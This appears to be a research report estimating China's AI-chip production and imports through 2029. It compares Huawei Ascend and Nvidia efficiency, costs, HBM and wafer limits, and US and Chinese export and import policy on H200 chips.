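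Huawei hasn't published power figures for these chips, so their compute per watt is partly guesswork. A CloudMatrix system, which uses the 910C, draws about 1.46 kW per chip, including the network and the rest of the system, and provides 520 H100e per megawatt. To match that, a 950DT system could draw no more than 0.97 kW per chip, a third less. This seems achievable because the 950DT has 40% less logic silicon than the 910C, though its higher memory bandwidth and faster links also need power. If it drew as much power per chip as the 910C system, it would provide only about 350 H100e per megawatt.

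Planned performance rises quickly in later chips, but compute per watt will probably improve much less. Epoch notes that the 950 and 960 both use SMIC's current process, and that the 970 will probably use one with only 20% more transistors per square millimetre. Most of the planned gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package, which raises power use almost as much as performance. If a 970 system needed 20% less energy per operation than the CloudMatrix (an illustrative assumption), it would give about 650 H100e per megawatt in 2028, still about half of what the GB200 gives.

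Huawei can gain most from lower precision. Multiplying 4-bit numbers takes roughly a quarter of the circuitry needed for 8-bit numbers, so a chip designed around them can do four times as many operations with similar silicon. The 960PR is designed this way, as are the planned 970 and 980. In 2025 Xu planned for the 970 to reach 4 PFLOPS at 8 bits and 8 PFLOPS at 4 bits, but Huawei now plans for 3.6 and 14. Rubin is nearly five times as fast as the 970 at 8 bits but only two and a half times as fast at 4 bits. Rubin also has only about a third more memory bandwidth than the 970, or half more using Epoch's figure of 22 TB/s for Rubin.

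Better packaging of the optical links will also reduce power use. The system that saves 550 kW links 4,096 chips, so the saving is about 134 watts per chip, or 9% of the power a 910C draws in a CloudMatrix.

Nvidia's efficiency is rising faster. Epoch reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, Blackwell (the generation that includes the B200, GB200 and B300). The cloud company CoreWeave measured this for inference, running the DeepSeek R1 model on a pre-production rack. The figure is not a ratio of peak arithmetic, and it depends heavily on how fast each user gets an answer.

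A server can group many users' requests and process them together, which raises total output but slows each user's answer. Answering faster requires smaller groups, which reduces Blackwell's output much more than Rubin's. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, compared CoreWeave's results with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300, the newest Blackwell system. Rubin's output per megawatt was about 2 times the GB300's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about 4 times at 200. It reached 5.4 times only at 300 tokens a second, a speed the GB300 can barely manage.

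Nvidia advertises still larger gains. It claims up to 10 times more tokens per megawatt than the GB200, but that comparison uses Blackwell results from 2025, before a year of software improvements. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports 30 times the GB300's throughput, measured on AI agents that write code and build up very long contexts.

The twofold figure is the safest for comparing whole fleets, because it covers ordinary serving speeds. Doubling the GB200's 1,240 H100e per megawatt gives about 2,500, or 100 million H100e from 40 GW. The CloudMatrix would then provide about a fifth as much computing per watt, and the hypothetical 970 system about a quarter, so fifty gigawatts of Chinese chips would be worth 10 to 13 GW of new American capacity in 2029. Dylan Patel's estimate of 20 GW looks right if the American data centres contain Blackwell systems, but too high if they contain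 Rubin or its successors. Nvidia plans another generation, Feynman, on an even denser process for 2028.

### Does cheap electricity make up for inefficiency?

Patel and colleagues argue that the CloudMatrix's power use is "relevant but not a limiting factor in China", where chips are scarce but electricity isn't. They are right about physical supply. A common, stronger claim is that cheap electricity also cancels the economic disadvantage. This can be tested with ChinaTalk's cost comparison for a 400-megawatt site over three years.

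ChinaTalk assumes that industrial electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States, and that the site draws 60% of its maximum power on average. It also assumes that construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. A CloudMatrix costs about $8 million and a GB200 rack $2.6 million. Staff and water add less than 2% to the cost. The output figures account for each system's memory limits.

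| Three-year cost of a 400 MW site | CloudMatrix 384 in China | H200 in China | GB200 NVL72 in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| AI hardware | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Electricity | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Output | 128,000 PFLOPS | 227,000 PFLOPS | 248,000 PFLOPS |
| Cost per PFLOPS | $54,000 | $73,000 | $41,000 |

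The CloudMatrix site costs about a third less to build and run than the American one but produces only about half as much computing, so each unit costs roughly 30% more. Electricity makes up 5% of the CloudMatrix site's cost. Even with free power, its cost per PFLOPS would fall only to about $51,000, still a quarter above the American figure.

Cheap buildings help much more. At the construction cost of the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, under $3 million per megawatt, the CloudMatrix site would cost at most $45,000 per PFLOPS, within 10% of the American site's cost. Inefficient chips need more electricity and more buildings for the same output, and the buildings are the larger expense. As a result, although China spends 40% less on construction per megawatt at ChinaTalk's prices, it spends about 50% more per H100e that the site can hold.

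ChinaTalk's figures put the cost of each PFLOPS nearly 80% higher at a Chinese site using H200s than at an American site, which contradicts its conclusion that the H200 would give China similar performance per dollar. However, the $450,000 price it uses for an eight-H200 server may be too high, and ChinaTalk notes that large cloud companies usually build their own servers around the chips. The H200's clearer benefit is that it nearly doubles the computing that the same 400 MW can produce.

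All of these totals depend mostly on hardware prices, which manufacturers don't publish. The CloudMatrix site comes to about $18 million per megawatt of IT power, less than half of what Epoch estimated for the VNET campus. If hardware costs more than ChinaTalk assumes, electricity is an even smaller part of the total. According to World Journal, Goldman puts the capital cost per unit of compute for domestic chips at two to four times that of imported chips, a larger penalty than ChinaTalk finds. Number format could explain this difference too. At ChinaTalk's prices, a CloudMatrix costs 1.9 times as much as a GB200 per 16-bit operation, and 3.7 times as much if the GB200 runs at 8 bits and the CloudMatrix can't.

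Huawei's chip compares better on memory than on arithmetic. Epoch assumes that a 950DT will cost around $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese operator might therefore pay no more than an American one for decode chips, although it would need more of them and more links between them.

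Local governments have tried to offset the cost of the extra power that domestic chips use. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered subsidies only to large data centres that run domestic chips, cutting their electricity bills by up to half, according to the Financial Times report that Zuhair describes.

For the same peak arithmetic, a CloudMatrix uses about 1.5 times as much electricity as H200 servers and 2.4 times as much as a GB200. At half the normal electricity rate, its power bill would be about three-quarters of the H200 servers' bill at the full rate, and 1.2 times the GB200's. But at ChinaTalk's site the discount would save only about $175 million over three years, or 2.5% of the total cost. As with Zhongwei's cheaper power, the saving matters more to landlords than to their tenants. A company that buys its own hardware would save more from a small fall in chip prices.

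Cheap power therefore makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but doesn't make them competitive on cost. To match the American site's output, a Chinese operator using CloudMatrix systems would need about 780 MW instead of 400, and roughly 390,000 Ascend chips instead of 155,000 Nvidia GPUs. China can find the extra 380 MW far more easily than the extra chips. Epoch expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in all of 2026. At the CloudMatrix's efficiency, these would draw only about 1.7 GW, or 4% of the 40 GW of IT power in the forecast.

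## How many chips China can make

By the end of 2029, China could make enough chips to use between 11 and 31 GW of the 40 GW of IT power in a fifty-gigawatt buildout. The lower half of that range is more likely, because Chinese factories still make very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### From wafers to chips

A chip factory's capacity is the number of wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, that it can start processing each month. The number of dies that fit on a wafer depends on the area A of each die in square millimetres:

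**dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150²) ÷ A − (π × 300) ÷ √(2A)**

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the wafer's edge. A wafer fits about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size of each of the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 950. It fits only about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size of those in the older 910C.

Yield is the share of dies that work. Because defects land at random, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. At that density, yield would be about 35% for the 950's dies and 18% for the 910C's. A wafer would then give about 50 good dies for the 950 or 14 for the 910C, and the 950 wafer would contain twice as much working silicon.

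Packaging joins two logic dies with their memory, and some chips fail at this stage. Epoch assumes that 80% survive. Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, cites a Washington think tank's estimate that Huawei had enough dies for a million 910Cs but could make only about 750,000, which implies a survival rate of 75%.

For 1,000 wafers of 950 dies, the steps are:

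**143,000 dies → 50,000 good dies → 25,000 pairs → 20,000 finished chips → 10,000 H100e**

That would use about 20 MW of IT power at the 520 H100e per megawatt of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. This assumes there is memory for every pair of logic dies. If there isn't, Huawei stores the surplus dies, and the number of memory stacks determines how many chips it can finish.

### Epoch's estimate for 2026

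Epoch forecasts 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice its estimate of 800,000 for 2025. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, and Epoch expects it to make 5.9 million in 2026. In computing power, Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents are under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

Epoch builds the 1.5 million from each source of memory. The H100e column applies its conversion rates to the units.

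| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

A third of the chips therefore use foreign memory, and those chips provide about 43% of the computing. Most of that memory came from a stockpile. SemiAnalysis found that China had bought 13 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them.

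Epoch assumes that 80% of the HBM stockpile went to Huawei. At 16 GB a stack, Huawei had about 166 million GB. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million GB, including chips lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs at 128 GB each. Epoch adds 150,000 chips because smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It infers the smuggled amount from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. The stockpile should run out in 2026.

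Huawei also depended on foreign logic dies. SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC had made for Huawei in violation of export controls, and expected Huawei to use them up by mid-2026.

Shipments so far are roughly in line with Epoch's total. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. It would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million, a big jump, though the 950DT was not due until the last quarter.

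Earlier models were less accurate. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. It was right about the HBM shortage but considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory, and that chip makes up half of Epoch's count.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. His aggressive case doubled each figure. Huawei shipped about 800,000 chips in 2025, matching the aggressive case, which McGuire had described as twice the highest public estimates. Epoch's figure for 2026 is halfway between his two cases. McGuire and Epoch both still find that Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, because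 even the aggressive case is small compared with Nvidia's output.

### Chinese-made HBM

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory company, and the smaller XMC have begun making HBM. Epoch's forecast to 2028 counts only Huawei chips that use this Chinese HBM.

Epoch takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers buy more. It assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip.

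If CXMT's capacity rises steadily in 2026, only about 100,000 wafers will end up in finished chips that year, compared with 360,000 if it made 30,000 a month for the full year.

On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 120,000 H100e with Chinese HBM in 2026 and just under a million in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of Nvidia's total.

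CXMT has not yet shown that it can follow this path. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026, and Huawei has not named the supplier of the HBM in its own chips. CXMT has started producing HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable, according to *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (Hindustan Times).

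This low yield doesn't necessarily mean that Epoch's 2026 figure is too high. Huawei's share of the 100,000 wafers would be about 85,000, including XMC's. Each 950DT needs 32 memory dies (four stacks of eight), so making Epoch's 240,000 chips would take about 90 good dies per wafer. If a wafer holds around 500 dies (an illustrative figure), that is also a yield of close to a fifth. The 2028 figure is more doubtful because it relies on both a large expansion and better yields.

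DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, but at the CloudMatrix's efficiency they would use only about 155 MW of data-centre power.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to move production to HBM slowly. A worldwide shortage of ordinary memory helped raise its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), more than seven times that of a year earlier. Moving wafers to HBM, where four-fifths of the output currently fails, leaves fewer for ordinary memory that sells at high prices, though Beijing may push CXMT to convert anyway.

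### Logic dies

SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity for Ascend logic dies. It estimated SMIC's capacity on its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM.

Epoch's 2026 count includes 1.07 million 950-series chips. At the yield worked out above, making them would take about 53,000 wafers, or 4,400 a month. That is around a tenth of SMIC's capacity on SemiAnalysis's figures, which supports SemiAnalysis's conclusion that memory is the tighter limit.

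The investment bank Morgan Stanley has much lower figures. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI* reports that the bank expects China's advanced capacity to rise from about 8,000 wafers a month to 20,000 in 2027, 42,000 in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030, with yield improving to about 50%. The figure of 8,000 looks too low for the whole country, because making 30 million phone chips a year at a 70% yield would alone use nearly that many wafers. The 30 million is illustrative, though Epoch says Huawei's phones sell in the tens of millions. Morgan Stanley may be counting only the wafers for AI chips.

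Logic-chip production matters much more at fifty gigawatts. Filling 40 GW of IT power with chips like the 910C would take about 21 million H100e. At 10 H100e per wafer, that is 2 million wafers over three years, or about 57,000 a month. A 50% yield would cut that to about 40,000. On SemiAnalysis's figures, SMIC could supply that if it gave most of its advanced capacity to AI chips. On Morgan Stanley's figures, average capacity from 2027 to 2029 would be about 36,000 wafers a month, too little even at the higher yield.

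Analysts disagree about how well SMIC's newest process, N+3, works for large chips. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 and confirmed that SMIC can use the process for production-quality phone chips. But in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects yields on large AI chips to be too low for the process to be viable. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, reported in December 2025 that the older N+2 process had the best stability and yield.

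Epoch says that Huawei makes the 950's compute dies on N+3 and had the chip in mass production in early 2026. IDC's shipment count combines the 950 with older models, so it doesn't show how many 950s shipped. Still, 400-square-millimetre dies should have better yields on this process than the larger ones TechInsights considered.

SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the packaged processor, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Wafers started after about April 2029 would therefore be finished too late for the forecast period. Huawei is adding two dedicated factories that could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now, but their ownership is unclear. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports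 that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity from 2027 until the middle or second half of 2028.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei makes only about half of China's AI chips by number. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) gives the following shipments in China for 2025.

| Company | AI chips shipped in 2025 |
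|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 |
| MetaX | 66,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 |
| Others | 133,000 |

These add up to about 1.64 million chips. Huawei shipped half of them, but Epoch puts its share of domestic AI computing at 80%, so the other companies' chips must have had, on average, about a quarter of an Ascend's performance. If Huawei's share is still 80% in 2026, all Chinese companies together will make about 1.1 million H100e, enough to use 2.1 GW of IT power.

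Estimates of unit shipments for 2026 vary more. TrendForce expects China's shipments of high-end AI chips to rise 83% to 5 million, according to Global Times. IDC's figures for the first half of the year imply a market of about 2 million chips. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of those, so Huawei and all other Chinese companies supplied at most 1.3 million. Doubling that for the full year gives 2.6 million, about half of TrendForce's figure. TrendForce must either expect much higher shipments in the second half or include smaller chips that IDC leaves out.

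Cambricon, the best-known independent designer, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. According to 3DTested, JP Morgan forecast a lower figure of 300,000 to 350,000 large dies from SMIC. TrendForce warned that mass production of Cambricon's next chip could slip into the second half of the year. Tom's Hardware argues that if Cambricon came close to its target, it would show that SMIC's N+2 process can produce far more AI chips than outsiders believe.

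Chinese companies have some of these chips made abroad. Until November 2026, foreign factories could supply advanced chips to Chinese designers without a licence if they certified that they had checked the customer themselves. A new US rule ended this, and TSMC and Samsung have started to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. ByteDance and Baidu may have to turn to SMIC and CXMT, where they would compete with Huawei for the same wafers and memory, so their extra orders would add little to the national total.

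Market-share forecasts are a poor guide to how many chips China can make. UBS expects domestic suppliers to provide nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. China could reach that share without making more chips if imports fell far enough.

### How many gigawatts domestic chips could fill

Only chips made from 2027 to 2029 count towards the fifty gigawatts, because nearly all of the 2026 output will go into data halls that are already open or about to open.

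The low case starts from Epoch's estimate for Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. Growth at a constant rate from 0.12 million H100e in 2026 to 1 million in 2028 puts 2027 at about 0.35 million. Output then doubles to 2 million in 2029, which roughly matches the growth in CXMT's wafers if its HBM capacity rises tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030, as Epoch thinks possible. The low case also assumes Huawei keeps making 750,000 chips a year with ordinary memory, its 2026 rate, which adds 0.38 million H100e a year.

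The high case is based on Epoch's most optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e. To grow from 880,000 H100e in 2026 to 15 million in 2030, the midpoint of that range, Huawei's output would have to roughly double every year, reaching 1.8 million in 2027, 3.6 million in 2028 and 7.4 million in 2029. The 2027 figure is close to McGuire's aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950 chips, or about 2 million H100e.

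Both cases add 25% for other Chinese companies, in line with Huawei's current 80% share. The gigawatts assume 520 H100e per megawatt.

| Output of all Chinese makers (million H100e) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total | IT power filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 11 GW |
| High case | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 16 | 31 GW |

With overhead included at a PUE of 1.25, domestic chips would use about 13 to 38 GW of the fifty. In 2029 alone, even the high case gives only 18 GW of IT power, or 22 GW of facility power, so imported chips would have to fill more than half of Dylan Patel's fifty gigawatts that year. Patel's estimate of 5 to 10 GW of domestic chips in 2028 is closer to the high case for that year (9 GW) than to the low case (3 GW).

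In the low case, Chinese companies' output falls from about 1.1 million H100e in 2026 to 0.9 million in 2027, because the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out before CXMT can replace it. Smuggled HBM would probably cover part of the gap. In the high case, output would have to double in 2027, just as the stockpile runs out. Huawei would also have to make 3.6 times as many H100e in 2028 as Epoch thinks Chinese HBM alone can support. The actual figure will therefore more likely be in the lower half of the range.

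The high-case scenario for 2030 also uses an optimistic figure for memory production, 2 million wafers a month. Epoch cites estimates of 1.4 million for all of China by the end of 2030, and SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to reach only 490,000. Huawei's newer plans barely affect the result, since its preliminary figures for the Ascend 980 give 3.6 H100e per chip, slightly less than the 4 that Epoch's scenario implies.

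In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would have access to 8.8 million H100e in 2027, about 65% of it on US-designed chips. The remaining 3.1 million or so, about 6 GW, includes everything China made in earlier years. Chinese companies made about 1.1 million H100e in 2026 and, at Epoch's conversion rates, roughly 0.7 million in 2025. That leaves at most 1.3 million for 2027, closer to the low case (0.9 million) than to the high case (2.2 million).

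In December, the research firm Rhodium Group tested a weak and an optimistic expansion of Chinese chipmaking. Its *Recursive Self-Denial* finds that if Washington enforces its controls strictly, American computing power in 2030 would be 17 times China's with the weak expansion and 5 times with the optimistic one. China would therefore have 3.4 times as much computing in the optimistic case as in the weak one, similar to the 2.8-fold difference between this report's two cases.

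The number of gigawatts filled is a poor measure of progress in chipmaking, because less efficient chips need more power for the same computing. With total computing unchanged, the high case would fill 25 GW of IT power instead of 31 if Huawei's chips reached 650 H100e per megawatt, the figure used earlier for a hypothetical Ascend 970 system. The low case would fill 16 GW instead of 11 if they reached only 350.

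### What could change the forecast

Better HBM yields are the quickest way to raise output. If 60% of CXMT's HBM were usable instead of 20%, it would get three times as much from the same wafers. Epoch's forecast for 2028 already includes some improvement, so the gain over the low case would be less than threefold. CXMT can get some of the equipment it needs. SemiAnalysis found that it could still buy tools from Japanese suppliers to make the vertical wires that connect the dies in an HBM stack, and could run older stacking machines more slowly without adding much to costs.

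Futurum's *Escape Velocity* gives a more optimistic forecast for CXMT, with HBM output growing 20.6-fold in eleven quarters. But that growth rate is close to the one behind the low case, because the wafer figures in Epoch's model rise twentyfold in twelve quarters. Futurum also says that CXMT is shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's report that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume.

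Smuggled memory could raise Huawei's chip output much faster than CXMT's production could. Epoch calculates that smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would raise its output from about 1 million to 11 million H100e, enough for another 19 GW in a single year. The memory would cost over $40 billion at a very conservative price, and Epoch calls that amount implausibly large. Smuggling a tenth as much would still double Huawei's HBM supply.

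Chips with ordinary memory avoid the HBM shortage, and Huawei may well continue with them after the 950PR. Epoch saw no sign of this in Huawei's roadmap, but the company's updated plans from September include a 960PR with a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. If SMIC gave these chips 20,000 wafers a month, Huawei could make about 4.8 million a year at the 950's yield and performance, enough to fill nearly 5 GW.

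950PRs are the easiest way to fill halls, but they yield less useful computing than the H100e count suggests. A 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so it is suited to reading a user's prompt but slow at writing the answer. The 4.8 million chips would also need about 600 million GB of ordinary memory, three times the capacity of the entire HBM stockpile, and ordinary memory is scarce too. Zhao expects supply and demand for AI-related memory to balance only after mid-2028.

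Higher logic yields would help little while the supply of HBM limits chip production. They would matter in the high case, which needs about 1.6 million wafers over three years at a 35% yield, or 1.1 million at 50%. Morgan Stanley's forecast allows for about 1.3 million. If that forecast covers all of China's capacity for AI chips, the high case would be impossible without better yields.

New Chinese lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on wafers, are less likely to matter by 2029. Shares in the Dutch lithography company ASML fell in July on a report that a Chinese state-backed company was starting to mass-produce such machines, according to Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage*. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, showed a model of a new machine in November, but it was a dry system, and the finest layers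 of a 7-nanometre chip need immersion systems, which print through a film of water. SemiAnalysis notes that SMIC can already buy some immersion machines capable of 7-nanometre work from ASML. More machines would let SMIC process more wafers, but Epoch doesn't expect China to make the most advanced kind until after 2030.

Huawei plans to use stacked logic in Ascend chips only from 2030, and it would also be hard to make at the size of an AI chip. At the phone chip's defect density, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies.

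## Imported chips: licences, purchases and smuggling

Chinese-made chips would fall 9 to 29 GW short of filling the 40 GW of IT power in a fifty-gigawatt buildout, so the buildout would depend heavily on imports. A powerful American chip can legally enter China only if both governments approve. Washington has allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 since January 2026, but Beijing has let in only small numbers, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

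### What Washington allows

US export controls limit how powerful a chip American companies can sell to China, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the limits. The first controls, in October 2022, covered arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 but kept their arithmetic speed, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits on arithmetic, and Nvidia switched to the much weaker H20, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

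| Date | US decision | Strongest Nvidia AI chip China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No general limits on AI chips | A100 (0.3 H100e) |
| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic and on links between chips | H800 (1 H100e) |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on arithmetic | H20 (0.15 H100e) |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Only weaker chips |
| July 2025 | End of the halt | H20 |
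| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | H200 (1 H100e) |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | H200, though Nvidia no longer ships it |

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Focus' *Трамп вимагав половину доходу Nvidia від продажу H200 Китаю* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told Congress that Trump had first asked for 50%.

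BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include buyer screening and independent testing in the United States. Two others limit volume. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers buy for use at home, and exports must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to those customers. If the first limit applies to each model separately, it will shrink as American companies switch from H200s to newer chips.

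The United States still bars sales to China of Nvidia's two newer generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. On 1 December 2026 Trump suggested he was not against selling Blackwell to China once newer chips make it "somewhat obsolete" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). Nvidia plans to ship Rubin in late 2026, so that condition could be met early in the forecast period. But this was a remark to reporters, and Congress is pushing for tighter controls.

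### What Beijing allows

Beijing bars foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding, which excludes Nvidia from many of the computing parks that local governments back. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan for a national computing grid costing 2 trillion yuan (about $300 billion), with at least 80% domestic technology. At the VNET campus's cost of $38 million per megawatt, that money would build and equip about 8 GW of IT power. If the 80% applies to spending, foreign suppliers could provide at most about 1.6 GW of that power.

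Private companies can import some chips, but only with permission. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report by The Information that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland.

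Nvidia said in May 2026, before any H200s had arrived, that it had largely conceded the Chinese market. Its later sales there were still only a small share of the roughly $100 billion a year that Huang told Congress the market could be worth. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips, an annual rate of less than $10 billion.

### What arrived in 2026

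The number of chips licensed is a poor guide to how many China received. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department licensed 879,000 Nvidia H200s and equivalent AMD MI325Xs for Chinese companies, which wanted 3.4 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. The licences covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

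Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had American clearance by May but had received no chips. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By early November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and roughly 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to import them.

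The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China. She gave no reason. Huang, who had resigned that month, has since returned as chief executive, but Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

Nvidia's revenue provides a check on these numbers. According to CNA, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on the unofficial Chinese market in October, three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out at $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. The $2.4 billion in revenue would cover 64,000 chips at that price, or 96,000 at an illustrative $25,000 for the chip alone. Both totals are consistent with deliveries of about 10,000 chips to each of several companies, but are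 far below 600,000, which would be worth at least $15 billion. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

IDC's shipment data for the first half of 2026 include 678,000 Nvidia chips, but very few of them can have been H200s, given Kessler's testimony. Most were probably weaker chips that need no licence, and some may have been smuggled.

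By contrast, an independent forecast from early in the year put China's total purchases and production for 2026 at about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal H200s would make up about 60% of the total and Huawei's domestically made chips about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei.

By Epoch's method a B300 is worth about 3.4 H100e, so the forecast comes to 1.1 million H100e, with a range of 0.5 to 2 million, and implies about 650,000 H200s. Deliveries to the mainland were probably under 100,000. The forecast was close to right about how many H200s would be available, if the Hong Kong figure is correct, but it didn't account for Beijing keeping most of them out. It also put Huawei's contribution at about 270,000 H100e, less than a third of Epoch's estimate. China will probably still end the year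 within the forecast's range, because its own companies should make about 1.1 million H100e.

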